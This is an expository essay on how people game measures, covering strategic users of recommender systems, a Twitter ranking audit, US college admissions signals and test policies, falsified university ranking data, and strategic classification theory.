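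When users do behave strategically, they can affect other people, because platforms learn about each user partly from the behaviour of similar users. Cen and colleagues describe a model by Haupt and colleagues in which users exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, which particularly affects minorities. But strategic ratings can also help minorities. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a system that keeps only the strongest patterns in its ratings. If everyone rates honestly, the system can serve the majority perfectly while recommending popular items to minority users who don't like them. Majority users can sometimes fix this by rating niche items higher than they think the items deserve. Under certain conditions, this improves recommendations for some users without making them worse for anyone.

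### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order.

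The ranking chose more emotional and more hostile tweets than the chronological list. The differences, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or the author's own | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
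| Reader's view of own political side | +0.08 |

The hostility row covers tweets whose authors expressed animosity towards a political out-group. Readers also reported stronger feelings of every kind the survey asked about, including happiness, but they didn't prefer the political tweets the ranking had chosen for them.

This is good evidence that engagement was a poor proxy for what users say they want. But the audit compared two selections of tweets that people had already written, so it can't show whether authors adapt to the ranking by writing angrier tweets. If they do, the audit understates the ranking's full effect, because the chronological list would also contain some of those angrier tweets.

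Older studies are harder to interpret because many found only that emotional posts get more engagement, which could happen because people choose to follow emotional accounts. Milli and colleagues point to a similar mistake about YouTube, whose recommendations many people suspected of leading viewers to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

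The evidence of adaptation comes from other work. The music experiment shows directly that users adapt, at least in a laboratory. Cen and colleagues cite research which finds that creators adjust what they make and how often they post. The clickbait models explain why creators would do this, but they don't measure how much of the anger on Twitter comes from these adjustments.

### Ranking by what users say they want

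One remedy is to ask users which posts they value and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues tried this by building a third timeline for each participant from the collected tweets that the participant most wanted to see. This timeline contained fewer angry, partisan and hostile tweets, but it may also have favoured tweets that people already agreed with. This part of the study was exploratory, and it only rearranged tweets that people had written while Twitter ranked by engagement.

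The change could be expensive for a platform. In earlier randomised experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Users also answer surveys far less often than they click on posts. One compromise, from earlier work by Milli and others, uses passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. Another approach is to measure whether users come back. Return visits seem closer to lasting value than clicks do, but the platform has to wait for them, and it is hard to tell which of the many posts on someone's last visit brought them back.

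Creators could game survey answers too, perhaps by flattering their audience's opinions. But in the two-creator model, a survey can work even if creators can game it. Suppose a unit of quality raises the survey score by 1 and a unit of gaming raises it by 0.4. If gaming takes half as much effort as quality, creators do better by investing only in quality, and the user's benefit rises from 0.08 to 1.67, as it would under a perfect measure of quality. If gaming takes only a quarter as much effort, creators make the same items as under engagement ranking, and the benefit is 0.02. A platform that ranks by surveys therefore has a reason to keep gaming difficult, whereas under engagement ranking, easier gaming raised quality.

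*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* notes that users could also give inaccurate answers to questions about their preferences to influence later recommendations. Switching to signals that users don't know about, such as how fast they scroll, works only until they find out. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry doubt that waiting longer before using new data would help either, because users tend to think about how a platform will use their behaviour rather than when.

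They recommend making strategic behaviour unnecessary. They call an algorithm trustworthy if it gives users no reason to behave strategically and guarantees them some minimum benefit. Platforms could move towards this by offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. For example, if the film service let its viewer set the share of comedies herself, she could click on all fourteen films she likes without spoiling her recommendations, and the service would learn that she likes six of the comedies.

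## Admissions: scores, grades, essays and rankings

American universities choose applicants mainly by test scores, school grades, class rank and essays. An applicant controls only some of these signals. Teachers decide her grades, her classmates affect her rank, and a tutor or an AI system may write her essay. The signals therefore differ in who can change them, how much effort or money that takes, and how much a university can still learn from them.

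### Test scores

The two national admissions tests are the SAT, which has a maximum score of 1600, and the ACT. Many colleges consider only an applicant's best result, so retaking the test is an easy way to raise a score. Suppose luck makes an applicant's SAT scores vary around the level her knowledge deserves, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Even if she learns nothing between attempts, the better of two scores will average about 23 points above that level, and the best of three about 34.

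Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020) report in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* that only half of SAT-takers retake the test, and that the rate is lower among low-income and minority students. To measure the effect of retaking, they compared students who scored just below a multiple of 100 with those just above it, who are otherwise similar but less likely to retake. In a 2018 version of the paper, they estimated that one retake raises the score colleges use by 0.3 standard deviations. Retaking also made students more likely to enrol at a four-year college, particularly low-income and minority students. Equal retake rates could close up to 10 per cent of the enrolment gap between income groups and up to 7 per cent of the gap between racial groups.

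Some of the gain from retaking a test comes from studying between attempts, which is improvement, and some comes from luck, which is gaming even though nobody cheats. The estimates don't separate the two. A university could remove the advantage of luck by averaging all of an applicant's attempts, which would also make the score more accurate. But it would have to see every attempt, and applicants would have less reason to try again.

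Coaching gets more attention and costs more. In the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *SAT scores are another way UC schools are closing their doors* (2026), a former student president at the University of California (UC) writes that she improved on her second attempt only because she had paid for lessons. The average effect seems modest. Derek Briggs reviewed the research for an association of admissions counsellors in *Preparation for College Admission Exams* (2009) and estimated the effect at about 30 points. The SAT has changed since then, and an average can hide larger gains for some students.

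If coaching seriously distorted scores, richer students, who can buy more of it, should earn lower college grades than poorer students with the same score. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern at several of the 12 most selective private colleges and found that students from less advantaged backgrounds did no better in college than their scores predicted.

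That is fairly good evidence that coaching isn't ruining the test at these colleges, but it isn't proof. Richer students may have other advantages once they arrive, such as better schooling or no need for a job, that could offset the effect of coaching in the data. The comparison also covers only admitted students.

### How well scores and grades predict

Friedman and colleagues found that test scores predict first-year college grades much better than school grades do. Among students of the same race, gender and family income, those with a perfect SAT score had a first-year grade point average (GPA, on a scale up to 4.0) 0.43 points higher than those who scored 1200. A high school GPA of 4.0 rather than 3.2 predicted a difference of less than 0.1, according to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation. By the SAT comparison, 30 points gained through coaching would predict a college GPA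 about 0.03 points higher if they reflected real learning, so even if they reflect none, the error is small for most applicants.

Results differ outside elite private colleges. Elaine Allensworth, a researcher at the University of Chicago, told The Brown Daily Herald (2024) that her study found school grades to be a stronger and more consistent predictor of graduation than test scores. She pointed out that it covered a general population of high school students before colleges had selected any of them. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* also reports results contrary to those from elite private colleges, using records of students who entered a large urban system between 2010 and 2019.

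These findings are compatible. Nearly all students at elite colleges had excellent school grades, so grades can't distinguish between them, whereas a public system admits students with a wide range of grades. The outcomes also differ. City Journal's *Which Colleges Need Standardized Tests the Most?* notes that almost all students at elite colleges graduate, so these colleges care more about who will do well than about who will finish.

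Better prediction may also change few decisions. City Journal describes a Harvard study of more than 13,000 applications to a master's programme, in which graduate admissions test scores substantially improved predictions of first-year grades. Much of the improvement was of little use because it concerned applicants the programme would have admitted anyway.

### Grades

A student's grades can rise because she learns more, which is improvement, or because her teacher marks more generously, which is gaming and takes the teacher almost no effort. Edgar Sanchez and Raeal Moore, in *Grade Inflation Continues to Grow in the Past Decade* (2022), found that the average high school GPA of students taking the ACT rose from about 3.2 in 2010 to about 3.4 in 2021, while their test scores did not improve. Sanchez and Moore work for the company that sells the ACT, which gains if people distrust grades,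 but other data support this finding.

A university can't simply subtract grade inflation, because schools inflate by different amounts and good and excellent students bunch together at the 4.0 ceiling.

The best-known recent evidence comes from the University of California, which stopped considering test scores for students entering from 2021. In its *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025), UC San Diego disclosed that the number of new students whose mathematics was below high school level had risen nearly thirtyfold in five years, to about one in eight. About one in 12 were below middle school level. (An early version of the report gave one in eight for middle school, and press reports have since attached the one-in-12 figure to high school standards.)

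Students' average school mathematics grades correlated only weakly with their placement, at about 0.25. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in Math 2, the most basic course, had a perfect 4.0 in high school mathematics. Of those below middle school level, 94 per cent had taken more mathematics than the university requires, and 42 per cent had completed precalculus or calculus.

The correlation would probably be higher among all applicants, because the university had chosen these students largely for their grades. But this selection can't easily explain why students with perfect grades needed to relearn fractions.

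The thirtyfold rise is harder to interpret. The following figures come from the UCSD Department of Mathematics' *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*. High-poverty schools are California public schools where more than three-quarters of pupils are poor, learning English or in foster care.

| Entering class | Placed in school-level mathematics | Placed in any course below calculus | From high-poverty schools |
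|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32 (0.5%) | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | 191 (2.5%) | 20.2% | 11.9% |
| 2022 | 390 (6.0%) | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| 2023 | 490 (7.0%) | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 916 (12.5%) | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| 2025 | 921 (11.8%) | 16.5% | 19.9% |

Much of the jump in 2024 came from a change in the measure. After a third of the students in one precalculus course failed it in autumn 2023, the department created a course in high school mathematics and moved many students down into it. Before that change, the rise from 2020 to 2023 was about fifteenfold. The share of students placed below calculus, which the change didn't affect, doubled by 2022 but has since fallen most of the way back.

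Even the fifteenfold figure may overstate the decline. Before 2021, the university could place many students by their SAT scores, so fewer had to take the placement exam. Some weak students in the 2020 class may never have taken it.

An article from Just Equations, a non-profit that works on equity in mathematics education, suggested another explanation, which was that the university had banned calculators from the placement exam in 2024. The department replies that most of the rise came earlier, and that the number of students placed below calculus fell in the year of the ban. That seems a good answer for the years up to 2023. For 2024, the department attributes most of the jump to its new placement rules and acknowledges that the ban may have contributed a little.

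It is also unclear how much the end of testing contributed. Placements rose sixfold in 2021, the first year without test scores, when the share of students from high-poverty schools had barely changed. But the 2021 class was also the first to apply during the pandemic. The next year, the university doubled its intake from high-poverty schools, and these schools supplied 159 of the 199 additional students in Math 2. Mathematics chairs at the other UC campuses, which had also stopped using the SAT and been through the pandemic, reported only twofold or threefold increases since 2019.

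The San Diego workgroup acknowledges that the campus had never used test scores "in a robust manner" for admissions, so dropping them can have changed admissions only to the extent that the campus had relied on them. Still, the mathematics department has found for two decades that the SAT mathematics score is the best single predictor of placement, so the university gave up a signal that could have helped it respond to the pandemic.

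Evidence from the whole UC system is more favourable to grades. The University of California's *Admission Outcomes and Student Performance* (2025) shows that high school GPA has become a stronger predictor of first-year GPA since the university dropped the tests. A study by Michal Kurlaender of UC Davis found no decline in the predictive power of high school GPA over 15 years.

Part of this could come from selection. When a university considers both grades and scores, the students it admits with weaker grades tend to have stronger scores, which partly hides how well grades predict performance. Once it ignores scores, that offset disappears, and grades can look more predictive even though they contain no new information. First-year GPA also covers every subject, and introductory mathematics is only about 5 per cent of the courses first-year students take, so grades could remain a reasonable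 guide to college in general while becoming a poor guide to mathematics.

UC San Diego first tried to fix the problem by calculating a separate GPA for mathematics and using it to reject some applicants to majors that require calculus. Several hundred people missed out on an offer of admission as a result, but the number of students who needed remedial courses didn't fall. The workgroup then proposed a Math Index, a statistical model that predicts each applicant's chance of a remedial placement from their grades, courses and high school. The model includes the high school because the workgroup's data clearly showed that schools don't all grade to the same standard.

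The university will see placements only for students it enrols. To check for selection bias, the workgroup suggests admitting a small random sample without using the index, which existing policy allows for up to 2 per cent of admissions. This would not stop schools and applicants from adapting, for example by adding an advanced course that teaches little to the transcript. Annual updates would help with that, but they would bring the retraining problems described earlier.

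### Class rank

General grade inflation doesn't affect class rank, because it leaves the order of students unchanged. But a student can improve her rank by moving to a school with weaker classmates.

Since 1998, Texas has guaranteed places at its public universities to students who finish near the top of their high school class, originally in the top 10 per cent. Suppose a student ranks 55th of 400 at a selective school, too low for the top 10 per cent. If she moves to her neighbourhood school and ranks 20th of 400, she gets a guaranteed place. The move doesn't make her a better student, and it may make her a worse one if the selective school would have taught her more. It also pushes the student who would have ranked 40th at the neighbourhood school down to 41st, so that student loses the guarantee.

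Cullen, Long and Reback (2011), in *Jockeying for Position*, estimate that as many as 25 per cent of the Texas students who could improve their chances of a place in the top tenth by changing high schools, and who had another school available, did so. They typically chose the neighbourhood school over a more competitive magnet school. Whatever their own race, they tended to displace minority students from the top tenth, although the net effect on minority students' share was slight.

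Students can also protect their rank through their choice of courses and schools. The owner of an Austin tutoring company told Community Impact (2017) that electives such as band or art can lower a student's GPA, and that she had heard of students transferring to less rigorous schools. This is only an anecdote, but avoiding art to protect one's rank is the kind of misdirected effort that multitask models predict.

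The rule's designers hoped to bring in students from schools that had rarely sent anyone to the state's leading universities. A study co-authored by the economist Kalena Cortes found little or no such effect over 18 years, and the traditional feeder schools continued to dominate. Strategic moves are unlikely to be the main reason, since most students never make one. Guaranteed admission doesn't help students who don't apply or can't afford to go.

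UC uses rank more loosely. It gives priority to students in the top 9 per cent of their school, and its readers compare each applicant's grades with those of other applicants from the same school. A student who changes schools is therefore compared with different applicants, but she can't gain a guaranteed place by moving.

### Essays

An admissions essay used to take the applicant's own time and skill, or a good deal of someone else's. Families with money could hire a consultant, and now anyone can get help from a chatbot at almost no cost. Higher Ed Dive's *Columbia reinstates SAT, ACT requirements for 2027-28* reports that nearly 500 UC faculty in the humanities and social sciences signed a letter in June 2026 arguing that AI makes essays less reliable evidence of whether students can reason and write.

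A chatbot helps weak writers more than strong ones, so their essays look alike and the university can no longer see the difference it wanted to measure. If a chatbot instead gave everyone the same help that consultants used to give a few, this cheaper help could in theory narrow the gap between rich and poor applicants. Applicants would then differ less in gaming ability, and essays might become more informative.

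*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (Jinsook Lee, AJ Alvero and colleagues, 2025) compared essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective university with essays that language models wrote in answer to the same questions. The generated essays were consistently distinguishable from the human ones. Telling the model an applicant's sex, race, location or family education did little to make its essays resemble those of real applicants from the same group. *Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Creative Diversity* (Kibum Moon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,200 admissions essays and found that each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay.

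This suggests that a university reading many AI-written essays would learn less about the people who submitted them. But in both studies the models wrote whole essays, whereas applicants can write their own drafts and ask a model to improve them, which is harder to detect. Neither study measures whether essays have become worse at predicting college results.

The closest measurement of a written signal losing its value comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them, and measured how closely each cover letter was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored letters before language models became available, but not afterwards.

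The old letters were informative partly because they took effort. A worker who could do the job well, and wanted it, had more reason to spend an hour on the application. This is Spence's signalling again, and it fails once a tailored letter takes a few seconds. Galdin and Silbert used a model fitted to the earlier data to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

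These last figures were simulated on the assumption that the signal is worthless. Unlike the employers on Freelancer.com, universities have grades and often test scores, and they ask for essays partly to learn about an applicant's life, which a chatbot doesn't know unless she tells it. The loss could therefore be smaller in admissions, though it would be larger at a university that had already given up test scores.

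### Why a college might choose to see less

A test-optional college lets applicants decide whether to submit a score, while a test-free one, like UC, ignores scores altogether. A college seems at first to gain nothing from either policy, because it can always give no weight to a score it sees.

Wouter Dessein, Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik offer an explanation for test-optional policies in *Test-Optional Admissions* (2025). In their model, a college disagrees with society about whom to admit and is worse off when its decisions look wrong to outsiders such as alumni, politicians or courts. The college can reduce this harm by seeing less information about applicants.

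Suppose a college wants to admit two talented musicians who scored 1250 and 1450, and outsiders think that nobody below 1340 should get in. If outsiders can see both scores, they will criticize the college for admitting the first musician. If neither applicant submits a score, outsiders can only judge them by their average, 1350, so they have no reason to object when the college admits both.

This works only if the musician with a 1450 is willing to withhold her score, so the college must treat a missing score from her at least as well as a 1450. An ordinary admissions reader would be more suspicious of a missing score. Suppose otherwise similar applicants have scores spread evenly from 1200 to 1600, and the college treats a missing score as the average, 1400. Everyone above 1400 will then submit, so those who don't will average 1300. If the college adjusts to this, everyone above 1300 will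 submit, and so on until the college treats a missing score as the lowest possible score.

The college can stop this only by committing to treat missing scores more generously than the facts warrant. Once the applications arrive, it will be tempted to break that commitment, much as the university in the linear model was tempted to raise its weight on the test. A test-free policy is easier to stick to because the college sees no scores and so can infer nothing from their absence.

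Under a test-optional policy, applicants submit their scores if these are above the level the college assumes for missing ones. Applicants below that level gain by withholding theirs, and others may lose their places to them. Dessein and colleagues also show how a ban on considering race, such as the one the US Supreme Court imposed in 2023, could lead more colleges to stop requiring tests. A college that can no longer openly favour certain applicants has more reason not to require a test on which they do less well.

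The model doesn't show that any particular college had this motive. Many dropped their test requirements in 2020 because the pandemic had closed test centres. The model is more useful for explaining why some kept the policy after the centres reopened.

Real applicants also seem to misjudge what colleges infer from a missing score. In a January 2025 paper on applicants to Dartmouth College, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine found that high-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college were 2.4 times as likely to be admitted if they reported their scores. Some had withheld scores that would have helped them. Many applicants didn't know that admissions officers consider an applicant's background when they interpret a score, so a score that is ordinary at a rich school can be impressive at a poor one.

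Published score averages can mislead applicants because they leave out students who didn't submit scores. Columbia University's median SAT score for students entering in 2024 was 1540, but only 44 per cent of them had submitted a score. An applicant with 1450 who compares herself with that median is comparing herself only with students who chose to reveal their scores.

### Bringing the tests back

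All eight Ivy League universities have restored a test requirement or announced that they will. Columbia was the last to announce, in June 2026, and its requirement takes effect in August 2027. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Ivy League brought back the SAT. Should UC follow?* (2026), Stanford, Caltech and the University of Texas have done the same. MIT and Johns Hopkins had already done so.

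Their stated reasons are similar. Columbia cited a faculty review that found scores to be a useful indicator of success. Dartmouth, Harvard and Yale added that scores could reveal promising applicants from poorer backgrounds. MIT repeated a 2020 UC analysis and found that test scores gave it information it couldn't get from school transcripts. This evidence is less independent than it looks from the number of universities, because several of the main studies share authors and cover the same small group of elite colleges.

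Most colleges have not followed. More than 2,000 institutions that award bachelor's degrees remain test-optional or test-free, according to FairTest, which campaigns to limit testing. In Higher Ed Dive's *Elite colleges are returning to the SAT and ACT. Will others follow?*, FairTest's director argues that grades predict college results better than the tests do, and that the tests discriminate by class and race. The article also cites a 2014 study of test-optional colleges in which students graduated at almost the same rate whether or not they had submitted scores.

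That result is weaker evidence against tests than it seems. A college that admits someone without a score presumably saw other strengths in her application. If it weighed those strengths against scores well, students admitted with and without scores would graduate at the same rate, even if scores were highly predictive.

The arguments about access are stronger. The Los Angeles Times article reports that a student from a small, poor mountain town told UC's governing board that paying for test preparation can mean going without household basics. The economist Jesse Rothstein told the board that the SAT adds a little predictive information, but that much of what it measures is family background. John Friedman, who led the study of elite colleges, compared the test to a thermometer that shows a fever it didn't cause.

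They may both be right, because a score can predict college grades accurately for rich and poor students alike and still reflect unequal schooling. Excluding low scorers would then raise average grades and deepen the inequality. Rothstein would instead admit these students and help them succeed, which depends on whether the university can afford the teaching. UC San Diego's workgroup thinks the university has limited capacity to do this.

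A university can also keep the score and adjust for applicants' backgrounds. Los Angeles Times' *Three state senators press UC to restore SAT test requirements* (2026) reports that a UC task force concluded in 2020 that admissions compensated for differences in scores between racial and ethnic groups. Rothstein replies that the diversity of admitted students rose after UC dropped the test, so the adjustment can't have been complete. The rise could also have other causes, since the number of Californian applicants grew by 18 per cent between 2020 and 2024 and UC San Diego deliberately took more students from high-poverty schools.

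Results since 2020 are mixed. The task force had warned that dropping the test could lower retention and first-year grades, but CalMatters' *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (2026) reports that both have risen. Grades in introductory mathematics have fallen for five years, and more than 3,000 faculty have signed letters asking for the tests to return. But the share of new students who had taken precalculus or calculus was already falling before the pandemic and the policy change. UC's faculty senate is due to make its recommendation by June 2027.

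Applicants are already responding to other universities' rules. The number of graduating students in California who took the SAT rose by 12.6 per cent in 2026, even though the state's public universities still ignored the scores.

### Universities as the agents

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks American colleges every year with a formula that combines measures such as graduation rates and reputation. In these rankings, the publisher is the principal, and the universities that want a higher place are its agents. For many years, the publisher relied on universities to report much of the data.

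Some of the gaming was legal. The formula rewarded classes with fewer than 20 students. In 2009 Catherine Watt, who had worked on institutional research at Clemson University, told a conference that Clemson had cut classes of slightly more than 20 students to below 20, while letting some large classes grow larger. A student in a class of 19 instead of 21 gains very little. A test-optional policy can also help a college's ranking, because its reported average score rises if weaker students don't submit theirs. *U.S. News* anticipated this by discounting the average when too few students had provided a score.

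Other universities reported false figures. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, published *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*. Columbia, then ranked second in the country, had told U.S. News that about 83 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated from its class listings that the share was between 63 and 67 per cent. He also questioned its figures for faculty qualifications and its figure for spending on teaching, which seemed to include the cost of treating hospital patients.

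*U.S. News* removed Columbia from the ranking that July. In September, Columbia admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods for some of its figures, and revised its share of small classes to 57 per cent. *U.S. News* then ranked it 18th. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students, while denying wrongdoing. Nobody has shown that Columbia falsified the data on purpose, but the errors were in its favour, and a university has little reason to look hard for mistakes that improve its rank.

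Temple University's business school in Philadelphia deliberately misreported how many new students in its online MBA programme had taken the GMAT, a business school admissions test. It said all of them had, when only about a fifth had, which made the average score look more representative than it was. *U.S. News* ranked the programme first in the country for four years running, and enrolment more than doubled. The school disclosed the false reporting in January 2018, and *U.S. News* withdrew the ranking. A federal jury convicted the former dean, Moshe Porat, of fraud in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison in 2022.

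One professor uncovered Columbia's case by comparing the reported figures with public class listings. *U.S. News* had no such check for most of its data, and auditing more than a thousand colleges would have been expensive.

In September 2023, U.S. News changed its college ranking formula. It dropped class size and the share of faculty with the highest degree in their field, both of which Columbia had misreported, along with alumni giving and students' high school rank. It gave more weight to outcomes, including the graduation rates of low-income students, and took more of its data from federal sources. U.S. News presented this as a shift towards social mobility, so the scandals may have been only part of the reason.

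The new measures are harder to falsify, but the ranking no longer gives universities credit for keeping classes small, which students care about. Vanderbilt University, which fell from 13th to 18th and so had an obvious interest in objecting, complained that the publisher had removed measures of teaching quality. Universities can still game graduation rates by making courses easier to pass or by turning away applicants who seem less likely to finish.

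## Strategic classification: choosing a rule that expects the response

*U.S. News* rewarded small classes for years before it dropped the measure. A principal that can predict how agents will respond could instead choose a rule that still works after they have gamed it. When the rule makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit an applicant, computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. The paper opens with a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better in class. If the school selects pupils by counting their families' books, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

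The model is a Stackelberg game in which the principal accepts or rejects agents based on their features, the facts it records about them. The principal knows what each change in features costs an agent, so it can work out agents' best responses in advance. It wants to accept the agents who were qualified before any features changed, so every change counts as gaming.

### The cheapest way in

The main result covers costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable. In the simplest case, each set of features has a fixed cost. Moving to a set with a higher cost incurs the difference, and moving to one with a lower cost incurs nothing.

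Suppose the school accepts homes with at least 60 books and a piano. A book costs 10, a piano costs 1,000, and a place at the school is worth 500 to parents. A home that just meets this rule has possessions worth 1,600, so any family whose books and instruments are worth more than 1,100 will buy whatever it lacks. That includes a family with 160 books and no piano, which in the model can exchange 100 books for a piano at no cost. The school would admit the same pupils if it instead accepted any home with possessions worth at least 1,600.

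The same reasoning applies to every rule when costs are separable. A rule affects who passes only through the lowest price among the features it accepts, so the principal can replace any rule with a threshold on price and has only that threshold to choose. Given a sample of agents with their ungamed features and true quality, the principal tries each threshold, works out who would pass after gaming, counts the mistakes and keeps the threshold with the fewest.

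Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this method comes as close as the principal likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against agents who game. This holds however complicated the true line between qualified and unqualified agents is. By their formula, about 400,000 examples are enough to come within 10 percentage points of that accuracy with 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and a search for one threshold should usually need far fewer.

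The best achievable accuracy can still be poor. If children from homes with expensive possessions did no better at school than other children, no price threshold would help the school choose between them.

The assumption that costs are separable is also strong. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under separable costs, moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction. Real families can't sell old books at full price to buy a piano, and an applicant can't give up a year of volunteering in return for a higher test score.

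Hardt and colleagues extend their method to agents who have several ways to game, each with its own separable cost, and use the one with the lowest cost. The principal then has to choose the thresholds for all of these ways together. With 1,000 examples and three ways to game, the principal has about a billion combinations of thresholds to check.

For general cost functions, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is hard because accepting one set of features lets in every agent who finds it worthwhile to adopt them, so the principal can't decide about one agent without affecting others. The proof concerns an accuracy gap that shrinks as the population grows, so it doesn't rule out an efficient method that always comes within, say, 5 percentage points of the best rule's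 accuracy.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They set by hand how hard it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features, such as the number of links, and simulated the spammers' responses. They deliberately gave their method inaccurate estimates of this difficulty, but it beat a standard classifier even when spammers could game only a little.

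*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeats the spam test with a standard classifier, which labelled 81 per cent of reviews correctly without gaming and about 54 per cent with it. Guessing would have got half of them right. The paper's method trains the rule on simulated responses and can handle costs that aren't separable. On other datasets, with quadratic costs, the method was nearly as accurate as a standard classifier on ungamed data.

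### Who pays for an accurate threshold

Suppose applicants' ungamed scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those with 0.5 or more are qualified. A place at the university is worth 1, and gaming costs 5 per unit of score, so an applicant will raise their score by up to 0.2 to get in. If the university sets the threshold at 0.5, unqualified applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 get in by gaming. If it sets the threshold at 0.7, only qualified applicants will reach it, and the university makes no mistakes. But those between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to game to get in, at an average cost of half the value of the place.

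| Threshold | Lowest ungamed score that gets in | Applicants misclassified | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.20 |

The average in the last column includes the qualified applicants who pay nothing. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this average the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They assume that agents pay to look more likely to succeed and can look less likely for free. Under that assumption, they prove that any rule more accurate than the naive threshold, here 0.5, also imposes a higher social burden.

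Social burden counts only the costs of qualified agents. In the example, total spending on gaming is the same at all three thresholds, because a fifth of applicants are always just below the threshold and spend 0.5 each on average. Raising the threshold moves this cost from unqualified applicants to qualified ones, who then have to game to get a place they deserved anyway. Milli and colleagues note that most of their results also hold for broader measures. If one counts everyone's gains and costs, the average applicant's payoff falls from 0.6 at the lowest threshold to 0.4 at the highest, entirely because fewer people get in.

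The university can also choose a threshold between the two extremes. A threshold of 0.6 achieves half of the possible gain in accuracy with a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues expect such a compromise to be right in many cases. Their examples include an aid agency that uses a model to find disaster victims. People in need may find it very hard to change their features, but the agency must also avoid giving much of its aid to people who have gamed the model.

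A compromise may sacrifice even less accuracy when agents have many features. In the model of social burden, every rule is equivalent to a threshold on a single scale, so rules can differ only in how high the threshold is. With more general cost functions, two rules can be about equally accurate and impose very different burdens. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* reports that a mild penalty during training reduced the burden and improved other social outcomes with little or no loss of accuracy.

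The lower threshold, 0.6, can also be stable. Half of the applicants who have gamed their way to exactly 0.6 are qualified, so the university gains nothing by turning them all away. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable. Milli and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the stable thresholds form a range that ends at the most accurate one. The university has no reason to change a threshold in this range after seeing the scores, whereas in the linear model of scholarships it had to resist changing its best rule.

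A high threshold may also be premature if agents need time to learn how to game. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A principal could start with the naive threshold and raise it as agents learn, so that qualified agents aren't burdened by a higher threshold before gaming begins.

### When gaming costs some agents more

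Suppose gaming still costs 5 per unit for half of the applicants, group A, but costs 10 for the other half, group B, who can therefore add only 0.1 to their scores. A threshold of 0.7 would be perfect for group A and 0.6 for group B, but the university has to use the same threshold for both. At 0.65, it admits unqualified members of A with ungamed scores as low as 0.45 and rejects qualified members of B with ungamed scores below 0.55.

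Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 misclassifies 5 per cent of all applicants, by admitting unqualified members of A, rejecting qualified members of B, or both. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. However the principal weighs the two kinds of mistake, its best rule never wrongly rejects anyone from the group that can game more easily and never wrongly accepts anyone from the other group. The result extends to several features when the effort needed rises linearly with the change in each feature, in which case each agent puts all her effort into the features that raise her score most per unit of effort.

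The most accurate threshold can especially disadvantage group B if each further point is harder to gain at higher scores. Hu and colleagues show this for two equally large groups with evenly spread scores, where gaining points is harder for B than for A by a fixed factor. The most accurate threshold is then the one that classifies everyone in A correctly, and its only mistakes are rejections of qualified people from B.

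Qualified agents who are accepted may still have borne unequal costs. In the example, reaching any threshold costs group B twice as much, so the gap between the groups' social burdens grows from 0.05 at a threshold of 0.6 to 0.20 at 0.7. Milli and colleagues find that a gap can also arise when everyone faces the same costs. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore increases the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. Milli and colleagues used real scores for this analysis but had to assume the cost of raising them.

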